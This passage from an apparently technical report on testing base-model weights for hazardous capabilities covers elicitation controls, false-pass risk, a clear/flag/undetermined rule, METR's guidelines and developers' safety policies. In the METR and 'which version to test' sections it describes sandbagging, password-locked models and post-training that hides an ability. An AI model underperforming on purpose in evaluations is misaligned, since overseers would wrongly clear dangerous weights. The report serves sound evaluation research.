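Cheng, Hao and colleagues ran a broader version of this control with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 base models, using 3,000 examples from one subject at a time. Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose readily after training on other subjects, which suggests that the ability was already there. Scores on logic puzzles, program simulation and questions about tables rose much less unless the training covered the same subject. Training on other subjects also did little for scores on the hardest tests, even in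 mathematics and coding. Gains that need training in the same subject could come from new skills or from practice with an unfamiliar kind of question. This control is therefore better at confirming that an ability was present than at showing it was absent.

An evaluator can combine these controls by tuning separate copies of the model on different data. Suppose a chemistry test gives these invented results:

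| Training data | Chemistry score |
|---|---|
| None, best prompt | 40% |
| 1,000 copying exercises in the test's format | 52% |
| 1,000 history questions in the same format | 54% |
| 1,000 chemistry questions | 61% |
| 10,000 chemistry questions | 70% |

The copying exercises state the answer in the question, so they can teach only the format. Results from these exercises and the history questions show that the best prompt understated the model's ability by about 14 points. The next 7 points are ambiguous, because the smaller chemistry set might have drawn out existing knowledge or taught the model something new. The rise from 61% to 70% looks more like new learning.

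To check whether the 10,000 chemistry questions teach the model new chemistry, the evaluator can tune a much earlier checkpoint, one that has seen little chemistry, on the same questions. If it improves as much as the model being tested, the questions are teaching the chemistry. The evaluator can also look at the questions that only the tuned copy gets right. If the untuned model solved most of them at least occasionally in 100 attempts, and more often than chance would explain, then tuning mainly made an existing ability more reliable.

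Based on the table alone, 54% is a defensible reference score for what the weights already hold, which puts the best prompt's bias at −14 points. The 70% score estimates what someone could get out of these weights by tuning them on 10,000 chemistry questions, and a decision about a safety threshold may need it too. The evaluator should publish both scores with their budgets, including the number of attempts, the decoding settings and the training data.

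## Screening base weights before fine-tuning

A screen is a quick capability test that helps someone decide what to do with a set of weights. A developer might screen a base checkpoint to decide whether to continue training, restrict access to the weights, publish them, or run a slower, more expensive test. The evaluator compares the score with a threshold chosen beforehand, such as 50% on a test of hazardous chemistry.

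The comparison can produce a false alarm, which flags weights whose reference score is below the threshold, or a false pass, which clears weights whose reference score is above it. A false alarm usually leads to some extra testing and delay. The harm from a false pass depends on the decision. A developer who wrongly continues training can test again at the next checkpoint, but one who publishes the weights cannot recall them, and anyone who has downloaded them can fine-tune them.

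### What a low score can show

If a model answers 70% of hard questions correctly, and the evaluator has ruled out leaked questions, lucky guesses and scoring errors, the model has the ability. A score of 20% shows only that the evaluator's protocol didn't elicit the ability. An evaluator may have a few weeks to try a few dozen prompts, while people who download published weights can try thousands over several years.

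How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how often the screen catches capable models. Let $\pi$ be the share of screened models whose reference score is above the threshold, and $d$ the share of those that the screen flags. If the screen never flags a model below the threshold, the chance that a cleared model is a false pass is

$$p = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose 20 of every 100 models are above the threshold and the screen flags 12 of them. It clears the other 88, of which 8 (9%) are false passes. If it instead flags 19 of the 20, it clears 81, of which one (1.2%) is a false pass.

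Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on the costs. If a false pass costs $C_P$ and a false alarm $C_A$, clearing the model has the lower expected cost only when

$$p < \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_P}.$$

If a false pass is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, $p$ has to be below 1%, and even the better screen isn't quite good enough. The same screen would be fine if a false pass were only ten times as bad.

### What a screen can reach

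Someone can get a higher score out of base weights in several ways, and a screen can't put a limit on all of them:

| Route to a higher score | Example | Can a base-model screen limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the format | Cut run-ons or fix the extractor | Yes, if someone reads the outputs |
| Elicit more of what the weights hold | Better prompts, repeated sampling, light tuning | Only up to the effort the evaluator made |
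| Train in new ability | Tune on a large set of chemistry questions | No |

Elicitation alone greatly changed the HumanEval score of another checkpoint that Li and colleagues tested. The model solved 18.2% of the programming problems with one attempt and no solved examples, and 36.6% in the developers' usual pretraining test. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 84.8% at least once. Under a 50% threshold, only the third score would flag the model, and that score is the relevant one if the user can test the programs.

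The same checkpoint's failure on every AIME2026 problem suggests that it lacks the mathematical ability to solve them. It doesn't limit what the model could do after more training in mathematics, because that depends on the data and computation used after the screen.

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) argues that tests of base models mostly measure stored knowledge, while the result of post-training also depends on how well the model adapts. It proposes predicting that result by testing whether a base model can tell a good response from one that deliberately breaks a single requirement. Such a prediction could help a developer choose between checkpoints, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what any of them could learn.

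Two models can also behave alike but respond differently to the same tuning. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares two versions of the same base model, one given only safety training and the other trained on harmful examples before the same safety training. Their behaviour matched closely, but when both were then trained on harmful data, the version with earlier exposure became unsafe sooner at all three model sizes tested. The study measured how often harmful requests succeeded, which reflects willingness as well as ability, so the result is only indirect evidence about hidden knowledge.

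### A false pass with real scores

The masked-token checkpoint from Baidu shows that a false pass can look secure. Suppose the developers had required a score below 50% on the 5,545 BBH questions with a fixed set of answers. The scores here are real, but the threshold is invented and BBH tests reasoning, not hazardous knowledge. The checkpoint scored 25.9% under the protocol (95% sampling interval 24.7% to 27.0%), so it would have passed by a wide margin. Yet about 69% of the same filtered outputs began with the correct answer.

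The interval covers only sampling noise, not bias. Cutting the outputs at the web-document token would have given an estimated 50% to 54%, just across the threshold, so this partial fix wouldn't have been conclusive.

An evaluator could make the same mistake in a field where developers do set safety thresholds. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports that using a line break as the stop string cut the post-trained Qwen3.6's score on a cybersecurity test from 85.9% to zero. An evaluator who relied on that zero would have cleared the model under any threshold.

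### A rule with three verdicts

A safer rule compares the threshold with the reference score rather than the score from one protocol, and lets the evaluator withhold a verdict. Let $T$ be the threshold and $[L, U]$ the 95% interval for the reference score on held-out items. Let $u$ be the share of outputs left unresolved because they are unfinished, unreadable or refusals, and $m$ a margin for untried elicitation methods.

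- **Flag** the weights if $L > T$.
- **Clear** them if $U + u + m < T$ and the protocol passes the checks below.
- Otherwise, the result is **undetermined**.

The rule treats high and low scores differently on purpose. An evaluator who finds one sound protocol with $L$ above the threshold can stop and flag the weights, because a wider search can only raise the reference score. Clearing them requires the full search. These invented cases use 1,000 questions, a threshold of 50% and a margin of 10 points:

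| Reference score | Interval | Unresolved outputs | $U + u + m$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% to 33% | 1% | 44% | Clear, if the checks pass |
| 30% | 27% to 33% | 12% | 55% | Undetermined |
| 42% | 39% to 45% | 1% | 56% | Undetermined |
| 56% | 53% to 59% | 1% | Not needed | Flag |

An undetermined result is a reason to read the unresolved outputs or try harder to elicit the ability. If the decision is urgent and irreversible, it is safer to treat the weights as flagged.

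Before clearing any weights, the evaluator should check three things:

- A blind reader finds few correct answers that the scorer missed.
- Refused questions get a second try as an exam page.
- The same screen flags a control model, which is a similar base model whose reference score is already known to be above the threshold.

The control matters most because it tests the whole protocol at once, so if a capable model also scores 25%, the screen is faulty.

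The rule gives the right result for the masked checkpoint. Run-on made about half of the filtered answers far too long, so $u$ is around 50% until someone has read them. That puts $U + u + m$ far above the threshold, so the verdict is undetermined. Once the evaluator counts the answers that begin correctly, the lower limit is about 68%, and the rule flags the weights.

The margin is the hardest part to justify. One approach is to take several comparable models, spend much more effort on eliciting each one, and record how far its score rises above the reference score from the normal budget. Suppose five models gain 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 points. A margin of 9 would have covered all five, but if the next model resembles them, it has a one-in-six chance of gaining more than 9. In general, the largest of $n$ gains is too small for the next model with probability $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% risk requires 19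 models. Few evaluators will have that many, so most will need a margin larger than the largest gain they observed.

A fixed correction taken from one model family can't be relied on for another. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared MMLU scores from generated answers with scores from letter probabilities read straight after a chat template. Generated answers scored higher by 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. The paper doesn't identify the models as base checkpoints, but the spread shows that one family's bias is a poor predictor of another's.

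### Which version to test

Researchers disagree about whether testing base weights for dangerous abilities is worthwhile. Those who would test only tuned models point out that post-training strengthens the abilities developers sell, such as programming and carrying out long tasks. Base models tend to do badly on such tasks, even with a good prompt. For instance, GPT-4's base model did poorly in a test by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

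Tuned models may refuse or hold back on questions about weapons or cybercrime. Evaluators usually address this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which developers have trained to do every task as well as it can, with no safety restrictions. Supporters of this approach expect a small amount of fine-tuning to remove most deliberate underperformance.

The argument for testing base weights is that post-training can hide an ability without removing it. For example, a chess program trained with rewards for close games and penalties for winning would drop in rating, but it would still need most of its chess knowledge to keep the games close. Testing the weights from before this training might reveal more of its ability. Base weights are also available earlier, before the developer has paid for post-training or given many people access. One advocate of base-model tests accepts that a helpful-only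 model would probably score higher, possibly much higher, but is wary of creating one.

Much of this disagreement comes from considering different tasks. Likelihood scoring can test a base model's knowledge of chemistry without asking it to follow an instruction, but it can't test the model's ability to run a long software project. The two sides also disagree less when they treat high and low scores as different kinds of evidence. A high score on a base-model screen is enough to flag a checkpoint early and with little effort, even if the screen misses problems elsewhere. To clear a checkpoint that scores low, the evaluator also needs to test a lightly tuned or helpful-only version.

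### METR's guidelines

METR's guidelines (2024) follow the "tune first" approach. They are part of a protocol for testing whether AI systems can act autonomously, but METR suggests that the advice on elicitation could help with any capability test. The goal is to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, since people may tune published or stolen weights.

Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator first gives the model at least basic tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. If there are several versions, the highest-scoring one counts. The evaluator then works on a set of practice tasks and sorts the failures into three groups:

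| METR's group | Example | Treatment on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Refusals, simple formatting errors, a token limit set too low | Fix every one |
| Real | Missing knowledge of a technical subject | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then let remaining failures count |
| Tradeoff | Careful checking that uses up the token budget | Either fix it on the final test or do the work on the practice tasks |

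Most faults that affect base models, including run-on and misread answers, would count as spurious. METR allows evaluators to fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is risky in a screen, because if every run-on counted as correct, wrong answers that ran on would raise the score. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that evaluators will overestimate ability if they wrongly treat failures as spurious.

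The guidelines also include ways to check the evaluator's work. A third party can read the transcripts of the final test and check that each failure is in the right group. The evaluator also runs the procedure on a well-known model to see whether the score is reasonable. An optional test uses a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password. If elicitation works, locking the model shouldn't change its score. This test would be a useful control for sandbagging, which ordinary prompt comparisons can miss.

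At the end, the evaluators describe every run that fell short of the best possible score. They also state that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance and that any safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the result.

METR hadn't run a full evaluation with this method when it wrote the guidelines, and had no experimental evidence that the groups behave as described. It calls the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR doesn't appear to have published a replacement. Its 2026 publications include external reviews of the finished analysis in Anthropic's risk reports.

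### What developers and regulators require

Under Anthropic's earlier policy, large decisions depended directly on capability tests. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy tied each capability level to required safety measures, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Under a policy like that, a test that wrongly places a model below a capability level removes the reason to pause.

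The tests behind such decisions sometimes lacked basic elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its record of policy changes that some evaluations had not used best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began to track the gaps. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. In one field, its tests weren't designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required, and Anthropic wrote that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, which is the same difficulty as setting $m$.

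Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, relies on published Risk Reports and arguments for safety instead of fixed levels. The reports cover all publicly deployed models, as well as models in internal use whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. A base checkpoint waiting for fine-tuning would usually fall outside that scope. The reports must include capability evaluations and their results, but the policy doesn't prescribe an elicitation method or a separate test of base weights for them. This omission matters because the policy counts harm through stolen weights among the risks to control, and a thief could fine-tune those weights.

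Other frameworks put more emphasis on elicitation. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework aims to approximate what an adversary could extract from the model OpenAI intends to deploy. It calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe adding such software so that the tests also cover systems people are likely to build with the model.

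The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to minimise under-elicitation, and lists fine-tuning and prompt engineering among the methods. It also provides for lighter tests during development, and a base-model screen could serve as one. None of these provisions is specific to base checkpoints.

A developer can state this aim without showing how it will meet it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on how they allow for later improvements to a model. One framework received 25% on this criterion. Its developer promised to prepare the test version with the tools a malicious user might add, but the assessors wanted more detail on how. They were particularly concerned about reasoning models, which users can often improve by using more computation on each answer.

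### Published hazard tests on open weights

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it tested a worst case by tuning them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It used reinforcement learning, with web browsing for biology and security challenges for cybersecurity. The tuned models scored below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open models. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

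This study measures what one well-resourced team could add through training, which no base-model screen can do. But the study started from a post-trained model, so it doesn't show whether testing the base weights would have given the same result.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from pretraining data, trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered data. The filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the subject and made them resistant to relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use such information when the prompt supplied it.

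The unfiltered model provides the control a screen needs. It scored higher under the same protocol, so a general failure to handle the format can't explain the filtered models' low scores. The researchers also used questions without lettered options, which guards against the trouble early checkpoints have with letters and against shortcuts in the options.

The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, chose a design that needs fewer resources. They tested each release candidate, and a version with its refusals removed, for malicious uses including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes tests in five languages, including Serbian as a lower-resource language with a different alphabet. Outside specialists in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological defence also received early access, and the safety lead's recommendation informs the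 decision to release. Removing refusals addresses one cause of a low score, but it doesn't show what a model could do after training on hazardous material.

None of these three projects appears to have tested chat templates and stopping rules in combination on the same hazard questions. Stopping rules don't affect likelihood scoring, but the template and the spacing before the answer still do. Nobody seems to have measured how many false passes a typical base-model screen produces in a hazardous field, so any figure for $d$ in such a screen is a guess.

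### What to report with a verdict

Readers need the details of the protocol to judge a screening verdict. *Inference for Reasoning Models* applied three extractors to the same saved outputs from Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, and got GSM8K scores of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. In a separate test of the same model and benchmark, raising the length limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the score from 51.6% to 93.2%. If the threshold were 70%, the choice of extractor or length limit would determine whether the model reached it.

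| Part of the report | What to include |
|---|---|
| Decision | The threshold, the action it controls, and whether anyone can reverse that action |
| Weights | The exact checkpoint, its tokenizer, and any tuning before the test |
| Prompt | The full text and token numbers, the start token, any template, and the examples in order |
| Scoring method | Letters, full answer texts or generated answers, with the position of the scored token and any length correction |
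| Generation | Decoding settings, number of attempts, length limit, end tokens and stop strings |
| Output lengths | The median and 90th percentile, the share with each stop reason, and the share that ran on |
| Extraction | The exact rule, how it treats several answers or none, and the errors a blind reader found in each direction |
| Unresolved outputs | Separate counts of unfinished, unreadable and refused answers |
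| Reference score | Its interval, the items used to choose the protocol, the separate items used to score it, and the full elicitation budget |
| Control model | Its known score and its score under this screen |
| Margin | Its size and the models or experiments behind it |
| Verdict | Clear, flag or undetermined, and the changes that would require a new test, such as further training or public release |
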